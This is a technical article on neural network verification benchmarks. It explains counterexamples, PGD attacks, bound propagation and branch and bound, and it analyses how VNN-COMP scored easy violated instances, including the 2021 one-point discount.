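# Easy violated instances in neural network verification benchmarks, and the use of adversarial attacks to filter or discount them

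## Verification instances, counterexamples and competition scores

Neural network verification means proving that a trained neural network meets a requirement on every input in some set, or finding an input that violates it. A program that attempts this is called a verifier. Ordinary testing runs the network on only a finite sample of inputs, so it can miss violations. This matters in safety-critical systems because a change to an image too small for a person to notice can flip a network's output.

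Researchers compare verifiers on yes-or-no questions about whether a network satisfies a given property. Often the answer is no, and random testing or a simple attack shows it within seconds. A verifier can then score points without proving anything. Since 2021, benchmark designers and the organizers of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, have dealt with such questions in several ways.

### The question and its negation

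A verification question has an input condition φ, which fixes the allowed inputs, a network $N$, and an output condition ψ. The formal statement in Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)*, is

$$\forall x:\; x \models \phi \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) \models \psi$$

In words: for every input $x$ that satisfies φ, the output $N(x)$ satisfies ψ. The negation is a search problem:

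$$\exists x:\; x \models \phi \;\wedge\; N(x) \models \neg\psi$$

An $x$ that makes the second formula true is a counterexample, a concrete allowed input on which the network breaks the property.

The field's labels, SAT and UNSAT, refer to the second formula, which confuses newcomers. They come from work on SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true. An instance is SAT if a counterexample exists, which means the network violates the property, and UNSAT if none exists, which means the property holds. The competition's property files follow the same convention, so each one describes what a counterexample would look like.

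The standard example is an image classifier. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. A network for it takes 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) and returns 100 scores, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. Suppose it classifies a photograph $x$ correctly as class $t$. The robustness property is that it still does so after any change of at most ε to each of the 3,072 numbers:

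$$\arg\max_i N(x')_i = t \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The number ε is the perturbation radius. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so the allowed inputs form a box centred on the photograph. A counterexample is an image inside that box that the network assigns to a different class. Other properties do not involve images, such as those for ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks whose five inputs describe the positions and headings of two planes. One of these properties requires that when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network ranks neither a strong left nor a strong right turn as the worst option.

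To express the property as a single number, let $f(x')$ be the score of class $t$ minus the score of a rival class. The rival loses whenever this margin is positive. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats verification as minimisation, finding the smallest value of $f$ over the box and checking whether it is above zero. For the classifier, this minimum must be positive against all 99 rivals.

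Refuting a property and proving it require very different work. One input with a margin below zero is enough to refute the property, however the verifier found it. A proof has to cover every point in the box, which can't be done by testing a list of points.

### The three parts of a verifier

Many verifiers start with methods that need little compute. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order in α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP 2026. An attack first looks for a counterexample, and if it finds one, the verifier skips the remaining steps. Otherwise, bound propagation tries for a quick proof. If that is inconclusive, branch and bound splits the problem into smaller ones until it has an answer or runs out of time.

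The attack is typically projected gradient descent, or PGD. Its standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who used it both to attack image classifiers and to train more robust ones. It needs a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the network with weights θ does worse at giving input $x$ its correct label $y$. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes one jump, to $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$. PGD takes many smaller steps:

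$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step α. The projection Π returns the image to the allowed set $x+S$ if the step takes it outside. For the box of radius ε, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original. A verifier can use the same procedure to minimize the margin $f$ from a large batch of starting points at once. A tool that only searches in this way, and cannot prove that a property holds, is called a falsifier.

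PGD's result depends on its starting point, so users run it again from new random points in the box, which are called restarts. To test how much restarts matter, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and five from CIFAR-10. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that gradient-based methods will rarely do much better than PGD, but conceded that their experiments could not exclude isolated points with a far higher loss.

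A failed attack does not prove that the box contains no violation, because the search checked only some points and gives no information about the points in between. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, a 2026 paper on how verifiers should split questions, states that a verifier still cannot discard the region a failed PGD attack searched.

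PGD can miss every violation that another tool finds in a benchmark. SoundnessBench, used in the 2026 competition, contains counterexamples that its designers built to be hard for PGD to find. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs PGD and then bound propagation, found no violations among the benchmark's 60 instances, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Because the designers chose these instances to defeat attacks, the gap is weak evidence of how often PGD misses violations on ordinary benchmarks.

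A counterexample proves that the property is violated, and anyone can check it by running the network once. The only complication is rounding. Computers evaluate networks in finite precision, so two programs can give different results for an input almost exactly on the boundary between satisfying and breaking the property. For 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy the input condition exactly and re-ran the network themselves in a fixed software environment. They allowed an error of $10^{-4}$ on the output condition. A counterexample that needed this allowance still earned points, but it did not count as proof that another tool's answer was wrong.

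An easy SAT instance is a violated instance for which random testing or a simple attack finds a counterexample. Whether an instance counts as easy depends on the attack and its budget, since PGD may find no counterexample in ten restarts but find one in a thousand.

### Proving that no counterexample exists

Bound propagation, the second part, computes guaranteed limits on the network's output layer by layer. The nonlinear steps are the difficult ones. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If the input to a ReLU is always positive or always negative over the box, the ReLU is linear there and needs no approximation. If the input can take either sign, the ReLU is called unstable, and the method encloses its bent graph between two straight lines. CROWN, a widely used version of bound propagation, carries these linear bounds backwards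 from the output until it has a single linear function of the input that lies below $f$ everywhere in the box. The minimum of this function over the box is easy to compute, and if it is above zero, the property holds.

A one-neuron network shows how CROWN works and how it can fail to prove a true property. Take $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/2 + 1/4$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 1/4, at $x = 0$, so the property $f(x) > 0$ holds. CROWN may use any line $\alpha x$ with slope α between 0 and 1 as a lower bound for an unstable ReLU (this α is not PGD's step size). With slope 0, the lower bound for $f$ is $-x/2 + 1/4$, which falls to −1/4 at $x = 1$, so the proof fails. A negative lower bound is therefore no evidence of a violation, because the true minimum may be on either side of zero. With slope 1/2, the lower bound is exactly 1/4 and the proof succeeds. A variant, α-CROWN, searches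 for slopes that give better bounds.

When better slopes are not enough, the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem in two and computes bounds for each half. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that several earlier verification methods were special cases of this scheme. In the one-neuron example, the verifier can split at the bend of the ReLU. The function is $x/2 + 1/4$ for $x \ge 0$ and $-x/2 + 1/4$ for $x < 0$. Both pieces are linear and never drop below 1/4, so the proof is complete even with the poor choice of slope.

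In a larger network the verifier repeats this, setting aside each piece whose lower bound is above zero and splitting the others again. It can split the input box, as in the control problems that Li and colleagues discuss, or split on the sign of an unstable neuron. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) recommends splitting on neurons when inputs have many dimensions, as images do. If a concrete input gives a value below zero, the search ends with a counterexample. α,β-CROWN also repeats its attack inside the smaller pieces, where a violation may be easier to find, so for some SAT instances it finds a counterexample during branch and bound that the initial attack missed.

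Given unlimited time, this procedure can resolve every question about a ReLU network, because splitting every unstable neuron leaves only linear pieces. But $n$ unstable neurons can produce up to $2^n$ pieces. On graphics processors, α,β-CROWN can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once, but real runs have a time limit, and many end with the answer "unknown".

### VNN-COMP and its scores

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. The first edition was a "friendly competition" without a winner. Teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had between 4 and 40 processors, so the results were not comparable. Since 2021 the organisers have run every tool themselves on rented hardware of roughly equal cost, with standard file formats for networks and properties. Participants may tune a tool to each benchmark, but they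 fix its settings before the organisers publish the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

In the competition, an instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances that the organisers score together, for example one classifier with 100 photographs. Participating teams and outside groups, some of them from industry, propose the benchmarks and set the time limits. Under the 2026 rules, the limits within one benchmark can total at most six hours, enough for six one-hour instances or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances.

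A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong one. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing, and there is no bonus for speed. In 2021 the organisers gave only one point for a violation that a simple attack could find, but since 2022 all correct answers have earned full points.

The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark against the tool that did best on it:

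$$\text{benchmark score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{the tool's points}}{\text{the best tool's points}}$$

A tool with a negative total gets zero. The 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues for the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which has 200 instances, show the rule at work for five of the tools:

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Points | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 1,600 | 100.0 |
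| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 1,580 | 98.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 1,370 | 85.6 |
| NNV | 93 | 12 | 1,050 | 65.6 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 330 | 20.6 |

α,β-CROWN scored 100 although it left 40 instances unsolved, since the yardstick is the best competitor and not the full set of questions. SuperSimple proved nothing and still received a fifth of the winner's score.

The overall result is the sum of the benchmark scores, so every benchmark counts equally, however many instances it has. The effect of a single instance on the score can therefore vary widely between benchmarks. On cersyve, a benchmark of 12 instances about safety certificates for control systems, the best tools earned 120 points, and one counterexample added 8.3 to a tool's benchmark score. On safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances about sentence classifiers, the best tools earned 10,800 points, and one counterexample added 0.09.

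For most instances nobody knows in advance whether the property holds, so the scoring does not rely on known answers. *SoundnessBench* (2024), the paper that inspired the benchmark of that name, calls this lack of "ground-truth" a crucial limitation of existing benchmarks. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the reported violation if the tool supplies a valid counterexample and count it as wrong otherwise. They have no comparable check for a report that a property holds. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a violated property holds, but where the true answer is unknown, an unsound report loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

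## Why simple attacks settle many benchmark instances

A search for a counterexample can stop as soon as it finds one, while a proof has to cover every input in the box. If branch and bound splits an instance into 10,000 subproblems, it must verify all 10,000 to prove the property, and the instance stays unresolved if even one is unfinished when time runs out.

Counterexamples are also rarely isolated. The margin of a ReLU network is a continuous function of its input, so if it is below zero at one point, it is below zero at nearby points too. Suppose the margin at some input $x^*$ is $-d$, and moving the input by one unit changes the margin by at most $L$. Then every allowed input closer than $d/L$ to $x^*$ also violates the property, and an attack can succeed by finding any of them.

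Two things decide how hard that is: how much of the box the region fills, and whether the gradient leads there.

### A worked example with two inputs

Take a network whose margin is

$$m(x) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 + 0.5)$$

The starting point is the origin, where the margin is 1. The property fails if the margin drops below 0 anywhere in the box of radius ε around the origin. The lowest margin is $1 - 3\epsilon$, at the corner $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$, where $2x_1 + x_2$ is largest. So the property holds up to ε = 1/3 and fails beyond that.

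The inputs that break it are those with $2x_1 + x_2 > 1$. For ε between 1/3 and 1, they form a triangle in the corner of the box, with sides of length $(3\epsilon - 1)/2$ and $3\epsilon - 1$ along the edges. Dividing its area by the area of the box, $4\epsilon^2$, gives the share of the box that breaks the property:

$$p = \frac{(3\epsilon - 1)^2}{16\,\epsilon^2}$$

Random testing with 100 independent samples finds a counterexample with probability $1 - (1-p)^{100}$.

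| Radius ε | Share of the box that breaks the property | Chance that 100 random samples find it | Margin after one signed gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.35 | 0.13% | 12% | −0.05 |
| 0.40 | 1.56% | 79% | −0.20 |
| 0.50 | 6.25% | 99.8% | −0.50 |

At ε = 0.5, 47 samples are enough for a 95% chance of success. At ε = 0.35 it takes about 2,350.

One step of the gradient attack finds the violation at ε = 0.35 as easily as at ε = 0.5. At the origin the ReLU is active and the gradient of the margin is (−2, −1), so a step of size ε against the signs of the gradient lands exactly on $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$, the worst point in the box. At ε = 0.3 the same step reaches a margin of 0.1, which shows only that this corner is safe. Proving the whole box safe also requires knowing that no other point has a lower margin.

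Even here, the attack's success depends on its starting point. The ReLU outputs zero wherever $2x_1 + x_2 < -0.5$, so the margin is flat there and the gradient gives the attack no direction. At ε = 0.5 this region covers a quarter of the box, so an attack from a random point gets stuck one time in four. Random restarts fix this with little computation, because the chance that ten random starts all land in the region is about one in a million.

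Random testing falls much further behind gradient attacks as the number of inputs grows. If a margin is linear in the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image, with the same weight $w$ on each, a signed gradient step changes every number by ε in the harmful direction and lowers the margin by $3072\,w\epsilon$. A random point in the box raises some numbers and lowers others, so most of the effect cancels. The typical change (one standard deviation) is $w\epsilon\sqrt{3072/3} = 32\,w\epsilon$, so the corner that the gradient step reaches is 96 standard deviations out. Random sampling has practically no chance of finding even a violation that needs only a tenth of the gradient step's effect. Real classifiers are often close enough to linear within a small box for the comparison to hold.

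### Design choices that make violations easy

Every image has its own critical radius, like the 1/3 in the example. A single ε used for all images will be above the critical radius for some and below it for others. Proofs tend to be easy when ε is far below an image's critical radius, and violations tend to be easy to find when ε is far above it.

At a single perturbation radius, a network can be provably robust on some test images and have counterexamples on others. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with networks trained by a recent method for provable robustness. Ladner and colleagues report that one network for ε = 2/255 classified 83.5% of the images correctly. The verifier proved robustness for 66.0% of all images and timed out on 6.6%. By subtraction, about 13% of the correctly classified images have a counterexample.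 For a network of the same design trained and tested at 8/255, about 36% do.

The traffic sign benchmark has three networks with three images each, and it applies the same five radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15) to every image, which makes 45 instances. In 2026 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, and no tool proved a single property. The solving times appear to fall into groups of five, one per image, in order of increasing radius. If so, the smallest radius stayed unresolved for eight of the nine images and took 316 seconds for the ninth, while α,β-CROWN settled 34 of the 36 instances with larger radii in under six seconds each.

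Critical radii also depend on training. They tend to be small in a network trained only for accuracy, because its training does not push it to keep its answer constant around each image. The CORA benchmark uses one architecture, three image datasets and three training methods, one of them standard training and the others aimed at robustness. In 2026, tools found counterexamples for 127 of its 180 instances, and SuperSimple, the minimal PGD tool, found 126 of those.

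The networks with standard training cannot alone explain the violations. The benchmark checks each of its 60 properties under all three training methods, so standard training accounts for 60 instances. Even if all 60 were violated, at least 67 violations would remain on networks trained for robustness. Robust training increases the critical radius, but a large enough box will still contain violations.

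### TLLVerifyBench: random output thresholds

Benchmarks without images can also contain easy violations. TLLVerifyBench, proposed by James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, uses "two-level lattice" networks, an architecture that has fast dedicated verification algorithms. Each network has two inputs, both between −2 and 2, and one output. The property compares the output with a randomly drawn number, and the direction of the inequality is also random.

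Ferlez aims for the number to be equally likely to fall inside or outside the network's range of outputs. If it falls inside, some inputs give a higher output and others a lower one, so a counterexample exists whichever way the inequality points. If it falls outside, either every input is a counterexample or none is, depending on the direction of the inequality. Taken literally, this scheme would make three quarters of the instances violated (1/2 + 1/4), and in a quarter of all instances any input would be a counterexample. Ferlez acknowledges that the scheme "biases the benchmark towards verification problems for which counterexamples exist."

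A literal reading of the generator's description predicts 24 violated instances out of 32. Kaulen and colleagues report 17 in 2025, and there were only 12 in 2026, almost five standard deviations below the prediction. The generator probably differs from its description in some way, and the bias toward violated instances did not appear at all in 2026.

Finding violations still took far less time than proving properties. The gap was clearest for NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University that starts by running the network on sample inputs. In 2026 it found all 12 counterexamples, in 10 to 21 seconds each. It proved eight of the 20 true properties, in 37 to 562 seconds each, and failed to prove the other 12 within the time limit of about ten minutes. The year before, it found all 17 counterexamples but proved none of the true properties. α,β-CROWN took at most 1.6 seconds to find each of the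 2026 violations.

Sampling covers the input box well when the network has only two inputs. SobolBox, a tool that treats the network as a black box and tests evenly spread points before refining the most promising ones, also found every violation in both years.

### safeNLP: large boxes around sentences

safeNLP is the largest benchmark in the competition, with 1,080 instances and a limit of 20 seconds for each. Its networks classify sentences for chatbots. One recognises when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human, and the other recognises requests for medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list.

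To build a property, Marco Casadio and colleagues write many variants of a sentence by changing letters, changing words or rephrasing it entirely, while keeping its meaning. They convert each variant into a list of 30 numbers and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The property requires the network to give the same answer everywhere in that box. The size of the box depends on how far the variants spread, not on how much change the network can tolerate. Because the box has 30 dimensions, it also has a great many corners, most of them far from any variant, and a gradient attack moves toward the corners.

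About 60% of the instances are violated, 647 in 2025 and 662 in 2026. The designers trained both networks against PGD attacks inside such boxes, so this is another case where robust training left many violations. SuperSimple found all 662 in 2026. In a run of 190 consecutive instances, it found every violation in less than a second, while its quickest proofs took about 3.5 seconds. The proofs also varied much more in difficulty, and SuperSimple proved only 161 of the 418 true properties. One property in that run of 190 was proved by only three of the 13 tools, and PyRAT, which placed third overall, took 19.2 of its 20 seconds to prove it.

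Most of these instances are not easy for random testing. SobolBox found 203 of the 662 violations in 2026. In 2025 it found 215 of 647, and NNV, which relied on sampled inputs for its first search, found 176. So roughly a third of the violated instances have violating regions large enough for sampling to hit, and attacks find the rest by following the gradient. A benchmark designer who tests for easy violations with random inputs alone would miss most of them.

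### Violated instances that are not easy

A region can be small or isolated enough that neither method finds it. Take a single input $x$ between −1 and 1 and a margin with a narrow spike:

$$m(x) = 1 + \frac{x}{2} - 200\,T(x)$$

$$T(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.49) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.51)$$

$T$ is zero except between 0.49 and 0.51, where it rises to 0.01 and falls back. At $x = 0.5$ the margin is −0.75, so the property fails. Outside this spike, following the gradient moves the attack left until it reaches $x = -1$, where the margin is 0.5. PGD succeeds only if it starts inside the spike, which covers 1% of the interval, and takes steps small enough to stay there.

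The inputs that break this property fill 0.375% of the interval, almost three times the share in the two-input example at ε = 0.35, where an attack succeeded in one gradient step. Size alone therefore does not determine whether an attack succeeds. Branch and bound handles the spike easily, because splitting at the three bends leaves four straight pieces and makes the minimum at 0.5 obvious. Mądry and colleagues could not rule out isolated points like this in their experiments, and some benchmark designers now deliberately hide counterexamples this way.

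The 2026 results include several benchmarks where SuperSimple's PGD missed violations that other tools found:

| Benchmark | Instances | Violations found by any tool | Found by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 662 | 662 |
| CORA | 180 | 127 | 126 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 47 | 38 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 50 | 34 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 6 | 0 |

SAT ReLU has the most extreme geometry. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built it by turning random logic formulas into networks, with one input between 0 and 1 for each true-or-false variable. An input counts as a counterexample only if every coordinate is exactly 0 or 1 and the assignment satisfies the formula. The counterexamples are therefore isolated corners of the box with no volume, and a random point in the box has essentially no chance of being one. The continuity argument does not apply, because even the slightest move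 away from a corner leaves some coordinate that is not exactly 0 or 1.

PGD still found 34 of the 50, possibly because signed steps followed by clipping push inputs into the corners anyway. SobolBox found 10 in 2025 and 49 in 2026. Its 2026 version has a search mode for binary inputs that rounds samples to 0 or 1, which probably explains most of the increase. The instances had the same structure in both years, so a small change to the attack seems to have been enough to make the violations easy to find.

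Results on the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks depend just as much on the tool. These networks have only five inputs, so high dimensionality is not the obstacle. On one violated instance, Bright found a counterexample in 0.35 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 0.47. ACT, another verifier, needed 76 seconds, and SuperSimple, SobolBox and NeuralSAT found nothing within the limit of about two minutes.

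The zero for ml4acopf, a benchmark about power grids, arose because its designers adjusted the size of the box and the threshold until a simple PGD attack no longer found counterexamples easily. The violations that remain are the ones such an attack misses.

None of these results measures how large the violating regions are. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) criticises current evaluations for describing an instance's difficulty by little more than solving time, which depends on the tool. The counts of violations are also incomplete, since they include an instance only once some tool has found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN left 40 of the CIFAR-100 instances unsolved in 2026. If any of those are violated, they are hard violations missing from every count of how many violations PGD can find.

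## Awarding fewer points for easy violations

A competition can keep easy violations in its benchmarks but award fewer points for them, as VNN-COMP did in 2021. The organisers ran a simple attack on the instances and reduced the points for violations it found.

### The 2021 rule

The points for each instance, as Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, list them, were:

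| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct report that the property holds | 10 |
| Correct report of a violation that random tests or a simple attack missed | 10 |
| Correct report of a violation that random tests or a simple attack found | 1 |
| Incorrect report | −100 |
| Bonus for the fastest tool on a solved instance | +2 |
| Bonus for the second fastest | +1 |

An aircraft collision-avoidance instance, property 2 on network 4-2, shows how full-value points worked. The property holds, and according to *vnncomp2021 results*, VNN-COMP's repository of official scores, the verifier nnenum proved it in 6.4 seconds and earned 12 points. Venus2 took 10.5 seconds and earned 11. Three slower tools earned 10 each, and the rest earned nothing.

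Bak and colleagues state the rule without arguing for it, but there is a strong case for it. The competition exists to compare verifiers, which, unlike test scripts, can prove that no counterexample exists. If finding a counterexample by trying random inputs earns the same 10 points as a proof that takes two minutes of branch and bound, part of every score depends on how many easy violations the benchmark's designers happened to include. Awarding one point for each easy violation removes most of this effect. Violations that need a real search still earn full points, so the rule does not penalise counterexamples as such.

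Discounting easy violated instances instead of deleting them also keeps them in the benchmark as good tests of soundness, because a counterexample is already known. A verifier that reports such a property as true loses 100 points, as it would on any other instance, and needs 100 correct easy violations to make up the loss. The organisers can also apply the same discount to every benchmark without asking designers to change anything.

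The 2021 rules handled hard violations less well. Tools did not have to submit their counterexamples, so when two tools disagreed, the organisers had no direct way to check which was right. They considered a majority vote and a rule called "odd one out", under which a tool was judged wrong if it alone contradicted all the others. They used the second for the published benchmark scores. A verifier that found a violation when all the others reported that the property held would therefore have lost 100 points instead of earning 10. Bak and colleagues acknowledge that the outvoted tool might be correct and recommend a standard format for counterexamples in future editions.

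### The attack behind the label

The organisers' attack is listed in the results as "randgen". The scoring script treated it as another entrant, so the tables also show the score it would have received.

Bak and colleagues do not say how randgen chose its inputs or how many it tried. Two years later, Brix and colleagues called it a simple adversarial attack, which could include gradient methods, but its name and results suggest random sampling. It found 28 violations on the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, and only five across all the other benchmarks, most of which use images.

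The missing budget is a real gap in the record, because the full-value violations may have survived a hundred random inputs or a million.

### ACAS Xu under the rule

The collision-avoidance benchmark, ACAS Xu, has 45 small networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network has five outputs, one for each possible advisory, and the system gives the pilot the advisory with the lowest output. The benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. In the original experiments, verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2021 competition allowed 116 seconds per instance, which adds up to just under the six-hour limit for a benchmark. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes the same 186 instances with the same time limit, so the benchmark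 was still in use after the competition stopped awarding fewer points for easy violations.

Most of the violations concern property 2, which covers a distant intruder that is much slower than the pilot's own aircraft. The network must not give "clear of conflict" the highest output, because that would rank it as the worst option. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks break this property, and that at least 2.35% of inputs violate it for network 2-7. Random testing can do well here, since at that rate 100 random inputs have a 91% chance of including a counterexample, and 150 have a 97% chance.

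The best tools in 2021 proved 138 properties and found 47 violations, which left one instance unsolved. Since randgen had found 28 of the 47, those 28 were worth one point each and the other 19 were worth 10. α,β-CROWN's published total of 1,732 points breaks down as follows:

$$138 \times 10 + 19 \times 10 + 28 \times 1 + 67 \times 2 = 1732$$

The last term is the bonus for the 67 instances on which it was fastest or tied for fastest.

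The most revealing entrant for this rule is DNNF, a falsifier from David Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matthew Dwyer at the University of Virginia. It rewrites a property as a robustness problem, so that attacks designed to make a classifier change its answer also work on properties of other kinds. In the competition it used PGD and found 41 of the 47 violations:

$$13 \times 10 + 28 \times 1 + 12 \times 2 = 182$$

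The same arithmetic fits the other tools, and it implies that ten of the 12 entrants found all 28 easy violations. Those ten include DNNF and the benchmark's winner, nnenum, so the easy instances did not separate them. The hard violations separated the tools slightly, as DNNF found 13 of the 19, two weaker verifiers found 14 and 16, and the leading seven found 18 or 19. The number of proofs varied by far the most, from zero to 138.

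Only NNV, which reported no violations, and NV.jl missed easy violations. NV.jl's total of −23 is consistent with 45 proofs, two hard violations, seven easy ones and five errors, with 477 points for the correct answers and a 500-point penalty for the errors.

### The same results at full value

The official results show the ACAS Xu table only with the discount, but the published totals are enough to calculate scores without it. Removing the discount adds nine points for each easy violation, so a tool that found all 28 gains 252. The last two columns below show this recalculation, which leaves the speed bonuses and penalties unchanged.

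| Tool | Proofs | Hard violations | Easy violations | Official points | Official score | Points at full value | Score at full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 138 | 19 | 28 | 1,910 | 100.0 | 2,162 | 100.0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 138 | 19 | 28 | 1,732 | 90.7 | 1,984 | 91.8 |
| Debona | 84 | 14 | 28 | 1,086 | 56.9 | 1,338 | 61.9 |
| RPM | 28 | 16 | 28 | 486 | 25.4 | 738 | 34.1 |
| NNV | 29 | 0 | 0 | 348 | 18.2 | 348 | 16.1 |
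| DNNF | 0 | 13 | 28 | 182 | 9.5 | 434 | 20.1 |
| randgen | 0 | 0 | 28 | 28 | 1.5 | 280 | 13.0 |

If easy violations earned full points, randgen's score would rise from 1.5 to 13.0 and DNNF's would more than double. α,β-CROWN's would rise by barely a point, because the same 252 points would be added to a much larger total and the winner would receive them too. Easy violations would make up 65% of DNNF's points and 14% of α,β-CROWN's.

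The order changes in one place if easy violations earn full points. DNNF passes NNV, which had 29 proofs and no violations and finished well ahead under the official rule. Whether this is a distortion depends on what the score is meant to measure, since DNNF settled more instances (41 against 29). It is an odd result for a ranking of verifiers, because randgen also found more than two thirds of DNNF's answers.

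The discount also reduces what a team gains by adding a random tester to its verifier. If NNV had run randgen before its own analysis and reported any violations it found, its ACAS Xu score would have risen from 18.2 to 19.7 under the 2021 rule. If easy violations had earned full points, its score would have risen from 16.1 to 29.0, although it would have been no better at proving properties.

These figures come from the benchmark where the discount applied to the most violations. On the handwritten-digit benchmark mnistfc, where randgen found no violations, DNNF earned full points for all seven of its own. Its benchmark score there was 9.1, almost as high as its score for 41 violations on ACAS Xu. Each instance counts for more on mnistfc because the benchmark is smaller, but the discount accounts for much of the difference in points per violation.

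### The speed bonus on easy instances

As written, the rule included a speed bonus that partly offset the discount for easy violations. The fastest tool on each solved instance earned two extra points, which could triple the score for a one-point violation but added only a fifth to a 10-point score.

Speed is also least informative about a tool on easy violations. An attack that succeeds at once takes less time than the program needs to start. The organisers subtracted start-up time, which ranged from 0.2 seconds for the verifier Marabou to 52.2 seconds for RPM. They counted every remaining time below one second as one second and treated gaps of up to 0.2 seconds as ties. Any number of tools could share first place and receive two points each, so a bonus on an easy violation would mostly have gone to every tool with a quick attack.

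The published totals suggest that the organisers never awarded the speed bonus for easy violations. On ACAS Xu, nnenum's 185 correct answers were worth 1,598 points, and the remaining 312 points in its total were for speed. It was fastest on 155 instances, for 310 points, and the other two points must come from two second places. It therefore received a bonus on 157 instances and none on the other 28, which matches the number of easy violations. α,β-CROWN's results fit the same pattern on two other benchmarks. On the database-indexing benchmark nn4sys, it solved 75 instances, two of which randgen had also solved, and was fastest on 73. On marabou-cifar10, it solved 53, one of them easy, and was fastest on 52. The scoring script probably gave easy violations a flat one point, regardless of the written rule.

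This affects the recalculation slightly. If easy violations were ordinary 10-point instances, they would presumably earn speed bonuses too, up to 56 points per tool on ACAS Xu. DNNF's score at full value would then be between 19.6 and 22.7 instead of 20.1.

### One point, none, or a sliding weight

The choice of one point over zero made little difference to the scores. With $w$ points for each easy violation and the speed bonuses unchanged, the ACAS Xu scores would be:

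| Points per easy violation | α,β-CROWN | DNNF | randgen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 90.7 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 91.2 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 91.8 | 20.1 | 13.0 |

One of the better reasons for awarding one point instead of zero is that it rewards a tool for reporting a counterexample. At zero points, a tool whose own random test had found one would gain nothing by reporting it, and under the 2021 method of settling disputes it would have run a small risk of losing 100 points. A positive value also keeps the benchmark score defined if every instance is an easy violation. The score is calculated by dividing by the best tool's points, which would be zero if easy violations earned nothing. With one point each, the best tool would score 100, although normalisation would then cancel the discount completely.

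The jump between levels is a harder problem for any two-level rule. Suppose 0.1% of the allowed inputs violate a property and the labelling attack tries 1,000 random inputs. It finds a counterexample in 63% of runs. The violation is then worth one point if the attack finds it and 10 if it doesn't, so the attack's random seed can change the score of every tool that found the violation by nine points.

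A sliding weight would remove the jump. The organisers could run the attack many times with different seeds and award one point plus nine times the share of runs that failed, which comes to about 4.3 points in this example. This would add little computation, since each run is quick and the organisers wouldn't have to measure the violating region exactly, which takes much longer. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), which bounds the probability that a network's output is unsafe, a branch-and-bound method used for comparison ran out of time on every ACAS Xu test.

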